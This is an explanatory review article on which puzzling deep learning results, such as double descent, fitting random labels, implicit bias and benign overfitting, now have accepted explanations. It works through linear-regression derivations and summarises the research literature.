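# Which puzzling deep learning phenomena now have accepted explanations

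## The puzzles and what would count as explaining them

Deep learning builds software by fitting a neural network to examples instead of writing the rules by hand. A neural network is a mathematical function that passes its input through many simple layers, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Engineers choose the layout and the data, and an automatic procedure sets the parameters. Modern language models and image generators are all built this way. Much of the practice grew out of trial and error, and since the mid-2010s researchers have repeatedly found results that existing learning theory had not predicted. Some of those results now have good explanations, while others have several competing ones.

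### How training works

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of a deep learning system: an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The architecture is a function $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are wrong. Averaged over the $n$ training examples, it gives the training loss

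$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the right answer for example $x_i$ and $\ell$ penalises the difference, for instance by squaring it.

The usual learning rule is gradient descent. Training starts from random parameters. At each step the computer works out the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

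$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

$\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. In practice each step uses only a small random batch of the data, so it takes less computation but is noisier. A random seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data.

A low training loss means little by itself, since a lookup table of the training answers would have a loss of zero. People care more about the test loss, which is the average error on data held back from training. A network that does well on such data generalises. Overfitting is the failure in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it also learns their accidental features. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, note that the word now means both fitting the data better than one should expect and predicting badly as a consequence. They keep only the first meaning,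 because deep networks often fit the data that closely and still predict well.

In classical statistics, choosing a model's size involves a trade-off. If ten noisy points are scattered along a gentle curve, a straight line is too stiff to follow the curve, while a ninth-degree polynomial can pass through all ten points but may swing wildly between them. A model of intermediate flexibility predicts new points best, so test loss plotted against flexibility is U-shaped. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote the textbook corollary that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". The interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. Larger models are overparameterised, and the classical rule is to avoid them.

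Most of today's language models are transformers trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and refines these lists layer by layer. Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a small network then processes each position separately. At the end, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is high when the token that came next had a low probability. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Transformers range from toy models with two layers and about 400,000 parameters to systems with hundreds of billions of parameters.

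### The puzzles

Each of the following results broke a particular expectation.

- Standard theory credited good generalisation to limits on what a model could fit, but Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an image classifier on randomly assigned labels and it fitted all of them. The same network, trained the same way on the true labels, classified about 86 per cent of unseen images correctly.
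- On the classical U, test error keeps rising once a model has grown past its best size. Belkin and colleagues found that it peaks at the interpolation threshold and then falls again, often below the earlier minimum, a pattern they named double descent.
- Gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss diverges if the bowl curves more sharply than 2 divided by the step size. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, saw the curvature of real networks climb to that limit and hover there while the loss, with some bouncing, went on falling.
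- Practitioners expected test accuracy to follow training accuracy closely, or to stall once a network had memorised its data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and got near-perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps, but near-perfect accuracy on held-back equations only after almost a million.
- Learning a task used to mean changing the parameters. A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with every parameter fixed, which is called in-context learning.
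- One might expect the test loss of so complicated a system to depend on its design in ways nobody could trace. Within a family of architectures it instead follows a scaling law, a simple power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute.
- If loss falls smoothly as models grow, abilities ought to improve smoothly as well. On some tasks, however, smaller models score near chance and larger ones well above it, and such abilities go by the name of emergent.

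Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that fitting noise without harm, benefiting from surplus parameters and double descent are puzzling only under theories that judge a model by how much it *could* fit. Older theories based on which solutions a model prefers can accommodate all three, and Wilson reproduces fitting noise without harm and double descent with simple linear models. This is a fair point about the first two items on the list, but it mostly doesn't address the others. Wilson counts in-context learning among the things that set deep networks apart.

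### Four tests of an explanation

There is no agreed account of what makes a scientific explanation good, as *From Observation to Insight* (2026) acknowledges. For the puzzles above, four tests do most of the sorting:

1. Derivation: the effect follows from a simplified model whose mathematics someone can solve.
2. Intervention: changing the supposed cause changes the effect in the way the account predicts.
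3. Prediction: the account gives correct numbers for measurements that played no part in building it.
4. Use: the account holds in models people use, and not only in small ones built to display the effect.

An account can pass one of these tests and fail another. A falling barometer predicts a storm fairly well, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause rain. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, illustrate the problem with a joke theory about neural networks. They rounded a network's parameters, counted the prime numbers among them, and showed that the count tracks test performance through both double descent and grokking. This works because neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a network with small weights has few primes, and the count rises as the weights grow. The theory fits the two curves it was made for, but it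 has no derivation, and there is no reason to expect that adding primes would improve a network.

Serious theories also pass some of these tests and fail others. If one replaces a network by its straight-line approximation around the starting parameters, training becomes as easy to analyse as linear regression, and theorists can accurately compute the expected test error. The theory therefore passes on derivation and, for linearised networks, on prediction. But the internal features of a linearised network barely move from their random start, whereas real networks learn theirs, so the theory often overstates how much data real networks need. Scaling laws, by contrast, hold in large models and guide how companies allocate compute, but Simon and colleagues concede that no framework can reliably derive the exponents, which set how fast loss falls.

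In the prediction test, a prediction should count only when it comes from something much simpler than the training run it describes. Otherwise, a list of every multiplication a computer performs when running a network would pass, since it is a perfect account of the network and predicts everything. Jeffares and van der Schaar call this account trivial. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses a similar case, an explanation that is accurate, causal and falsifiable but still not good, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

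A phenomenon is settled when one account passes all four tests and no serious rival remains. It is partly settled when the leading account passes some of the tests and its gaps are known. It is contested when rival accounts each have supporting evidence, or when researchers still disagree about whether the effect exists.

### Are the puzzles worth solving?

Jeffares and van der Schaar think much of the effort is misdirected at what they call edge cases, phenomena that are counterintuitive but hardly appear in practical systems. They name double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could be trained alone to match the full network's performance. They count 149 papers at NeurIPS 2024, one of the field's main conferences, that mention at least one of the three.

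Double descent tends to disappear with ordinary training precautions such as early stopping, and published scaling studies of language models generally do not show it. Grokking appears mainly on small algorithmic datasets, and researchers have had to artificially enlarge the initial weights to produce it on images or text. The known way to find a lottery ticket is to train the full network first, which the ticket was meant to make unnecessary. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, said in 2023 that people should no longer be working on it.

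None of this makes the explanations false. Two equally accurate accounts can differ in usefulness, so the paper distinguishes narrow ad hoc hypotheses, fitted to one odd curve, from broad theories that an odd curve can correct. Double descent was useful because it corrected a broad theory. Under the classical U-shaped curve, there is no reason to train a larger model once test error starts to rise, but if error can fall a second time, a larger model may be worth training. One objection is that no one can know beforehand which theory will prove useful. The paper's response is that funders and researchers make such guesses all the time, and that a noisy estimate is better than a random one.

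That seems right as advice on choosing problems, but it applies less widely than the title suggests. The paper accepts that an effect which appears in practice may deserve even a narrow explanation, and in-context learning and scaling laws both appear in practice. Its argument implies that the three edge cases probably fail the test of use, but it has no bearing on the other tests.

Simon and colleagues (April 2026) seek a broad theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with the mechanics of physics. It would describe how training proceeds and aim to predict coarse quantities, such as the loss, accurately in the average case, whereas older theory sought worst-case guarantees. They are optimistic partly because researchers know a network's exact equation of motion and can record every weight and gradient during training. They argue that the obstacle is complexity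 rather than opacity. They see signs of progress in exactly solvable models, the simpler behaviour of networks in the limit of infinite size, empirical regularities like the scaling laws, a growing understanding of hyperparameters (settings, such as step size, chosen before training), and the similar solutions that differently built networks reach.

Their best practical example is µP, a rule for how starting weights and step sizes must change with a network's width for it to keep learning features. The rule comes from analysis of infinitely wide networks, and it lets engineers tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one. Imbue's *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a summary by the company that employs Simon, reports that production-scale language model training uses µP. The derivation is still incomplete because it applies to the infinite limit and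 does not fully explain how well the settings transfer at the widths people train.

The paper's ten open directions, which the authors expect such a theory to resolve within a decade, are also a frank inventory of what is missing:

- solvable models of learning that is both deep and nonlinear
- a theory of the structure in natural data
- whether training implicitly minimises some measure of complexity
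- a formal definition of the features networks learn
- whether finite networks are approximations to infinite ones
- whether theory can eliminate all hyperparameters
- scaling exponents predicted in advance
- how the curvature of the loss bears on architecture, features and generalisation
- what makes a good optimiser
- in what sense differently trained models learn similar representations

Several of the puzzles are on this list, some of them nearly whole.

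The paper also answers several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. The paper replies that the systems worth explaining are recent, that the field has grown, and that major sciences usually took decades to form. Another is that solvable models are far too primitive compared with a language model. The paper answers that theories of single parts can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole, as with µP. Some critics hold that only a model's high-level behaviour matters. The paper compares its own subject to physics, the study of circuits inside networks to biology, and the study of behaviour to psychology, and expects all three to be needed. Others want a theory of data instead, and the paper calls for both.

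The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. The reply is that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably stay involved in any breakthrough, and that human oversight of AI will need a theory humans can understand. The second point is a forecast about AI, and it could prove wrong however good the theory is.

*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response on the forum LessWrong, considers this the weakest of the replies. Its main complaint is that the paper makes a better case that some theory will exist than that the theory will be broad or practical, and that the research so far has mostly explained known results after the fact. It makes an exception for methods like µP, but adds that simple toy models or plain experiment could have produced them. The reviewer also reports hearing from engineers that academic theory of this kind has not helped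 with language models. This seems hard to reconcile with Imbue's account, and neither side offers figures. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a more favourable response by someone who works in the field, says that computing a scaling exponent from first principles would be strong evidence for the theory. The exponent is a single number that depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm together, so a theory that got it right would be hard to dismiss as hindsight.

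## Why test error can rise and then fall as models grow

Theory explains double descent much better than it explains scaling exponents, which nobody can yet compute from first principles. In linear regression, a page of algebra gives the whole test error curve, with its classical rise, its peak at the interpolation threshold and its second fall. It is less certain how much of that algebra applies to deep networks.

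### From early sightings to deep networks

Researchers observed the peak in test error before the term "double descent" existed. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) lists work from 1989 onwards in which the curve or parts of it appear. Wilson uses this history to argue that double descent is hardly a modern deep learning phenomenon.

The better-known 2019 paper by Belkin and colleagues also claimed that the curve is general. Their cleanest experiment used random features: a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values, so training amounts to linear regression on that layer's outputs. With 10,000 handwritten digits as training data, test error followed the classical U, peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify at all, and then fell below the bottom of the U. Error was lowest in the limit of infinitely many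 features. For an ordinary two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes, test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, one for each pairing of an example with a class. Belkin and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the peak because it is narrow, because classical statistics usually works with a small fixed set of features, and because regularisation (any measure that discourages extreme fits) and early stopping both hide it.

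Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the curve in modern architectures. They trained versions of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, at many widths for 4,000 passes each over CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. In the main experiment, they first gave about 15 per cent of the images a wrong label, which stayed the same on every pass. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak at about the width where the network could just fit the training set, and fell again. They found the same pattern in plain convolutional networks and translation transformers.

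Whether a peak appears depends a good deal on label noise. Without it, the ResNets on CIFAR-10 showed only a plateau near the threshold, which grew into a peak as the noise increased. But test error peaked without added noise for ResNets on CIFAR-100 and for the translation models. Later replications are also mixed. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports a peak for small networks on handwritten digits at 10 and 20 per cent label noise, and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 even with none. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) concludes that the peak is not universal in deep learning. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) finds a peak in modular arithmetic with wrong answers mixed in, across several activation functions and optimisers.

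Nakkiran and colleagues think that label noise matters only as a stand-in for whatever the model cannot capture. If a fixed rule scrambled some of the labels but was too intricate for the network to learn, the network would behave just as it does with random errors, even though a perfect predictor could undo the scrambling.

They also noticed that anything which makes the training set harder to fit moves the peak towards larger models. More noise does this, and so do more examples and data augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images). The number of parameters therefore cannot locate the peak alone. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure $T$ as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly:

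$$\mathrm{EMC}(T)=\max\{\,n : \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))]\le\varepsilon\,\},$$

where $S$ is a random training set of $n$ examples. Their hypothesis is that raising this complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the actual number of examples, and may raise test error when the two are close. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 by rule of thumb and have no formula for how close is close.

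### The mechanism in linear regression

The analysis uses $n$ examples that follow $y = x^{\top}\beta + \varepsilon$, where $x$ holds $p$ features, $\beta$ holds the unknown coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is now noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs form the rows of an $n\times p$ matrix $X$. Least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the training data. Once $p$ exceeds $n$, infinitely many choices fit that data exactly, and the analysis takes the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues show in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) that gradient descent started from zero ends at this solution, so the choice reflects how people train models.

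A singular value decomposition of $X$ rotates the coordinates so that the problem splits into separate problems with one coefficient each. In direction $i$ the data supply one number, $z_i = s_i b_i + e_i$, where $b_i$ is the true coefficient, $e_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the singular value $s_i$ is large if the training inputs vary a lot in that direction. The fit is

$$\hat b_i = \frac{z_i}{s_i} = b_i + \frac{e_i}{s_i}.$$

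So the fit divides the noise by the singular value $s_i$. When the features are independent and equally variable (isotropic), the noise adds $\sigma^2\sum_i 1/s_i^2$ to the test error on average, and this part of the error is called the variance.

When $p$ is far below $n$, every $s_i$ is close to $\sqrt n$ and the noise adds little error. At $p=n$, exactly one set of coefficients passes through all the data, and it has to match the noise even in directions where the inputs barely vary. With 100 examples and 100 Gaussian features, the largest singular value is about 20 and the smallest is typically about 0.05, so the fit multiplies the noise in the direction with the smallest value by about $1/0.05 = 20$. Random draws of the data with an even smaller singular value are common enough to make the average error infinite.

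Beyond the threshold, the data do not constrain $p-n$ of the directions, and the smallest-norm solution has zero component along them. The singular values for the other $n$ directions grow with every added feature, because each example becomes a longer vector and the examples come closer to being perpendicular. The model can therefore fit the same noise with smaller coefficients spread over more features.

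There is a price, however. The solution lies in the span of the $n$ training inputs, which covers only $n$ of the $p$ dimensions, so on average it misses a fraction $1-n/p$ of the true signal $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$. This is the bias, the error that would remain with no noise at all. Belkin, Hsu and Xu give the exact sum for Gaussian features. Leaving out the noise in the test answer itself, it is

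$$
\text{error}=\begin{cases}
\sigma^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p-1} & p\le n-2,\\[2ex]
\lVert\beta\rVert^2\left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n-1} & p\ge n+2,
\end{cases}
$$

and infinite in between. For large $n$, with $\gamma=p/n$, Hastie and colleagues obtain a variance of $\sigma^2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ below the threshold and $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$ above it, with a bias of $\lVert\beta\rVert^2(1-1/\gamma)$. The two results agree apart from the $-1$ in the denominators, which matters only near the peak.

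For $n=100$ the formula gives the following values. The last column assumes a signal five times as strong as the noise, $\lVert\beta\rVert^2=5\sigma^2$.

| Features $p$ | Variance, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Bias, as a share of $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ | Total, in units of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 3.51 |
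| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 4.61 |

### When the larger model is the better one

The table has a peak, but the model with 1,000 features is still a poor choice. Its error is worse than at 200 features, much worse than at 50, and only a little better than the 5.0 that comes from always predicting zero. The bias keeps growing in this set-up, so after the peak, error falls only until about $p=180$ and then rises again. The set-up is also artificial because the true function always uses exactly the $p$ features in the model, so adding features makes the problem larger without providing any information that a smaller model lacks.

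The result changes if the smaller model lacks relevant features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu fix a true function of 100 features and let the model use a random $p$ of them. The missing features act as extra noise, which shrinks as the model grows. With 40 examples, a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, their formula gives the model with all 100 features an error of 0.67, including the noise in the test answer. No model below the threshold gets under 1.04, which is the error from using no features at all. The largest model does best here, in large part because the features are chosen at random. If the signal is concentrated in a few features and a statistician who knows which ones they are adds the best first, the same formula puts the lowest error at about 0.12, with 14 features. Large models therefore help when many features are useful and nobody knows which ones they are.

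Hastie and colleagues study a setup that seems closer to real data, in which a few hidden variables determine the answer and each feature is a noisy measurement of them. Every new feature helps average out the measurement noise, and the signal lies along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Test error then falls steadily beyond the threshold and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features, as people often see with neural networks.

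### Removing the peak

If small singular values cause the peak, suppressing their effect should remove it. Ridge regression does this by adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ to the average squared error, much like weight decay in a network. The factor that multiplies the noise changes from $1/s_i$, which grows without bound as $s_i$ shrinks, to $s_i/(s_i^2+n\lambda)$, which goes to zero. In the isotropic example, the best penalty is $\lambda=\sigma^2\gamma/\lVert\beta\rVert^2$. At the threshold, with the signal strength from the table, the large-$n$ formula of Hastie and colleagues gives an error of about $1.8\sigma^2$ with this penalty, compared with an infinite average without it. Choosing the penalty doesn't require knowing the true signal, because they prove that cross-validation (tuning on held-out examples) does equally well for large samples. When they apply the tuned penalty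 to a model with missing features, the best model size is close to the threshold, where the unpenalised model has its highest error.

In *Double Descent Demystified* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues reproduced the peak in test error with ordinary linear regression on real datasets. The peak disappeared when they removed the small singular values.

Deep networks respond similarly. Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of several networks helps most near the threshold. Averaging cancels errors that vary from one network to the next, so we would expect this result if the excess error there is mainly variance. Early stopping usually removes the peak, but it did not in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with no added noise.

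### Does parameter count measure complexity?

Some statisticians think the second descent is due in large part to a badly chosen horizontal axis, because parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), by Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, makes the argument most fully. The easiest case to follow is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. When Belkin and colleagues plotted double descent for forests, their axis first counted the leaves of a single tree and then, once the tree could fit the data, counted the trees in the average. Adding leaves makes a tree's predictions more jagged, while adding trees makes the average smoother. The plot therefore joins two different experiments, and error starts to fall where they meet.

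Curth and colleagues find a similar join in linear regression. With fewer than $n$ features, each new feature adds a direction for the model to fit. Beyond $n$, the number of fitted directions stays at $n$, and further features only change which directions they are. Curth and colleagues therefore replace the raw parameter count with an effective number of parameters. A linear regression's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the effective number is $n$ times the sum of squared weights, averaged over test inputs. In the isotropic example this equals $n$ times the variance column of the table: about 1,110 effective parameters at $p=110$, but only 101 at $p=200$ and 11 at $p=1{,}000$. Plotted against this quantity, their double descent curves take roughly the classical shape.

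*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applies the measure to neural networks on CIFAR-10. As the networks grow past the threshold, the number of effective parameters they use on training inputs keeps rising, while the number they use on test inputs falls. Wilson reaches a compatible result with effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. Effective dimensionality rises up to the threshold and then falls in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model.

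Curth and colleagues are right that a model with more parameters can be simpler in the sense that matters, and Nakkiran and colleagues had already given up raw parameter count for a related reason. But the critique is less damaging than it sounds. The effective parameter count is the variance divided by the noise level and multiplied by $n$, so a curve that mostly reflects variance is bound to look more orderly when plotted against it. The ResNet experiments changed only the width, so they involved no switch between axes. Engineers also choose the number of parameters, but they can measure the effective number only after training. Curth and colleagues show that double descent doesn't contradict classical statistics, and the explanation that small singular values cause the peak holds either way.

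### More data and longer training

The same formula implies that more data can increase test error. For a model with $p=110$ features, the variance is $0.85\sigma^2$ at $n=50$ examples, $11.1\sigma^2$ at $n=100$, and $1.24\sigma^2$ at $n=200$. Doubling the data from 50 to 100 brings the model close to its threshold, and at the signal strength used above, the drop in bias is too small to offset the rise in variance. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) analyses this case. Nakkiran and colleagues saw the same effect in translation transformers, some of which did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. In their image experiments the effect was usually milder, with four times the data bringing no improvement over a range of model sizes. They never saw more data increase test error when they stopped training at the best point.

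Double descent can also occur over training time. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained large ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise, test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. For medium-sized networks, error fell and then rose, while for small ones it only fell. They propose that longer training raises effective complexity, so a large enough network crosses the interpolation threshold partway through a single run. None of the runs they list without added label noise shows this second descent.

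The regression algebra explains only part of this. Gradient descent fits directions with large singular values before those with small ones, which is why stopping early works much like a ridge penalty. But the test error in any one direction falls and then rises at most once, as the model fits first signal and then noise. For test error to fall a second time, the model must learn different groups of features at different rates.

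Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, review three papers that explain double descent by differences in learning speed. Heckel and Yilmaz found that different parts of a network learn at different speeds, which produces two U-shaped error curves with different minima that add up to a double descent. When they adjusted the layers' step sizes so that the two curves lined up, the second descent disappeared. Stephenson and Lee removed double descent by deleting the slow features or speeding them up, and Pezeshki and colleagues derived it in a solvable linear model. Heckel and Yilmaz conclude that different learning speeds, rather than growing complexity, cause double descent, which contradicts the explanation from Nakkiran and colleagues.

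The interventions support the explanation based on learning speeds. But this explanation is better at accounting for a curve afterwards than at predicting one, because prediction requires knowing which patterns a network will learn slowly. Davies and colleagues build a small model with a rule of thumb that is learned quickly, a slower pattern that overfits, and a still slower one that generalises and eventually dominates. The model can produce either double descent or grokking, but they chose the settings for each by hand.

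### Why language models rarely show the peak

Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that regularisation, including the kind that early stopping and small random batches provide, may prevent the peak from appearing in scaling studies of language models and vision transformers. For language models there is probably also a simpler reason, which is that they typically train on most of their text only once or a few times in these studies. On a single pass every batch is new, so the model cannot return to a sentence to fit its quirks, and its training loss stays close to its test loss. Its effective complexity remains far below the number of examples, and in that regime bigger models do better.

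ImageNet contains about a million images in a thousand classes. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting it exactly might take one parameter per example and class, or about a billion parameters, which is more than many ImageNet models had. In a language model, every token is an example and the vocabulary supplies tens of thousands of classes, so the same rule puts the threshold for an exact fit much higher. The theory therefore predicts the smooth curves seen in language-model scaling.

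Repeating the data brings the threshold closer because each further pass lets the model fit more of the same fixed set of examples. Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation transformers on only about 160,000 sentence pairs for 80,000 steps, so the models went over the same text many times. Test loss peaked at an intermediate model size, even without added noise. These results show that the peak can occur with text, but the models are tiny by current standards, so the results don't show how many repetitions a large language model can tolerate.

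### Verdict

The peak in test error as models grow can be derived mathematically for linear regression and for networks with a random first layer. Hastie and colleagues connect their results to deep networks only where the weights barely move during training, and they warn that learning the features could change the behaviour. Interventions support the variance explanation more broadly, because penalties, averaging and early stopping generally affect deep networks as they should if variance causes the peak.

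The theory makes more precise predictions for linear models than for deep networks. In linear models, the formulas match simulations with as few as 200 examples. For a deep network, the theory predicts which way the peak will move when the noise or the amount of data changes, but not how high it will be, and finding the effective complexity requires training the networks first. The result has limited practical use because standard architectures show the peak mostly under training conditions that practitioners avoid.

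Double descent over model size is settled for linear regression and partly settled for deep networks, for which *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* reported in 2023 that there was still no accepted theory. Double descent over training time is also partly settled, but with less evidence. The explanation based on learning speeds is better supported, but it can't yet predict whether a given run will have a second descent.

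## Why networks that could memorise their data still generalise

Past the interpolation threshold, infinitely many parameter settings fit the training data exactly, and many of them predict badly. The second fall in test error therefore depends on which of these solutions training reaches. This is known for linear regression but harder to determine for deep networks. An experiment that trained networks on meaningless labels shows why.

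### The same network on true and random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of Inception, a convolutional image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, using either true or random labels. They kept the same settings for both and used neither weight decay nor data augmentation. Fitting the random labels took only a small multiple of the time needed for the true ones. Test accuracy was 85.75 per cent after training on the true labels and 9.78 per cent, about the same as guessing, after training on the random ones. Networks also fitted images of random noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception fitted 95.2 per cent of random labels without retuning.

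The architecture, size and optimiser were the same in both runs, so none of these alone can explain why only one of the trained networks generalised. This rules out several traditional measures of complexity. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well the models in a class can match random labels. If they can match any labelling, it takes its maximum value and its bound on test error is trivial. Parameter counts don't explain the difference either. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can assign any values to $n$ inputs of dimension $d$, which comes to only about 102,000 weights for their cropped CIFAR-10 images.

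Explicit regularisation does not explain the result either. Adding weight decay raised test accuracy only from 85.75 to 86.03 per cent, and training on random crops of the images raised it to 89.31. On ImageNet, removing every such measure lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points to 59.8 per cent, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance.

### Which solution gradient descent reaches

Another candidate explanation is the implicit bias of the training procedure, which is its tendency to reach particular solutions when many fit the data equally well and the loss has no term favouring any of them.

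The regression analysis in the previous section relied on one such bias, that gradient descent started from zero ends at the smallest-norm solution. This is because each step changes the weights by a combination of training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain such a combination. Only one combination of the inputs fits all the labels. Any other exact fit differs from it by a vector perpendicular to every training input, and adding that vector increases the norm.

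The smallest-norm solution can predict well. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a kernel method, which amounts to linear regression on a large fixed set of features, and got a test error of 1.2 per cent. But the norm was a poor guide to accuracy. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform raised the norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the error. Norms measured with different features are not really comparable, which seriously limits their use for deep learning because every network learns its own features.

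Classifiers usually train on a logistic or cross-entropy loss, which behaves differently. If a flat boundary can separate the classes, larger weights always lower the loss, so no finite solution is best. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the thing to study is then the direction of the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the largest-margin solution, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. With labels $y_i=\pm1$, the weights after $t$ steps are

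$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\lVert w\rVert^2\ \text{ subject to } y_i w^{\top}x_i\ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$. The reason is that an example's influence on the gradient shrinks exponentially with its margin $y_i w^{\top}x_i$. An example with margin 10 has about 22,000 times the influence of one with margin 20, so late in training the examples nearest the boundary determine its direction.

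Gradient descent approaches the largest margin very slowly. The gap shrinks like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why further training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors. They also note that plain gradient descent has this bias towards the largest margin, but that an adaptive optimiser such as Adam changes it.

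Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. Networks with ReLU activations have this property if they have no bias terms (constants added within each layer). Once such a network fits its training data, a smoothed version of its margin, normalised for the size of the weights, never decreases. The weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin, but the margin in that direction may not be the largest possible. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes infinitesimally small steps.

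In experiments on handwritten digits, the margin kept growing after the network had fitted the data, both with and without bias terms. Raising the step size as the loss fell made the margin grow much faster, as theoretical analysis had suggested. *Position* (2026) proposes looking for the same trend in the last-layer features of more complex models.

Implicit bias alone doesn't explain why the network in the random-label experiment generalises when trained on true labels but not on shuffled ones. Gradient descent tends towards a small norm or a large margin in both cases, but the network trained on shuffled labels predicts no better than chance on new data. The bias improves generalisation only when it favours patterns that are really in the data.

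### Strong patterns before weak ones

Deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps between layers, show one such preference. They can represent only linear functions, but their training is nonlinear because the layers' weights are multiplied together. Simon and colleagues treat a 2014 analysis by Saxe and colleagues as the standard result. The analysis assumes that inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights are aligned with the patterns in the task. Under these assumptions, each pattern linking inputs to outputs evolves separately during training.

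Suppose a pattern has strength $s$ and two layers carry it with equal weights $a$ and $b$. The network's current estimate is $u=ab$, and for very small steps it follows

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u).$$

Growth is slow at first because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight, which starts small. It then accelerates and levels off at $s$. Starting from $u=0.001$, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at about $t=1.0$, and one of strength 1 at about $t=3.5$. The stronger pattern is learned first because of the extra layer, since in a single-layer model the equation is $du/dt=s-u$ and both would be half learned at $t=0.7$.

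If real regularities produce strong patterns and noise produces weak ones, the network learns most of the signal before it fits the noise. Simon and colleagues report this only as a hypothesis about generalisation, although nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions first. Small starting weights and greater depth strengthen this tendency. But the order of learning cannot fully explain why a network still generalises after training until it has fitted every wrong label.

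### Where the noise goes

A model can fit noise exactly and still predict well if the noise has little effect away from the training points, which is called benign overfitting. The 1,000-feature model in the earlier regression table is only a partial example, because the noise adds little to its test error but the fit loses 90 per cent of the signal.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when the smallest-norm fit to noisy data also keeps the signal. This depends on how the inputs' variance is spread across directions, and the directions unimportant for prediction must greatly outnumber the training examples. A few high-variance directions can then carry the signal, while the fit spreads the noise thinly over many low-variance ones. New inputs barely vary along any of those, so the noise hardly changes the predictions.

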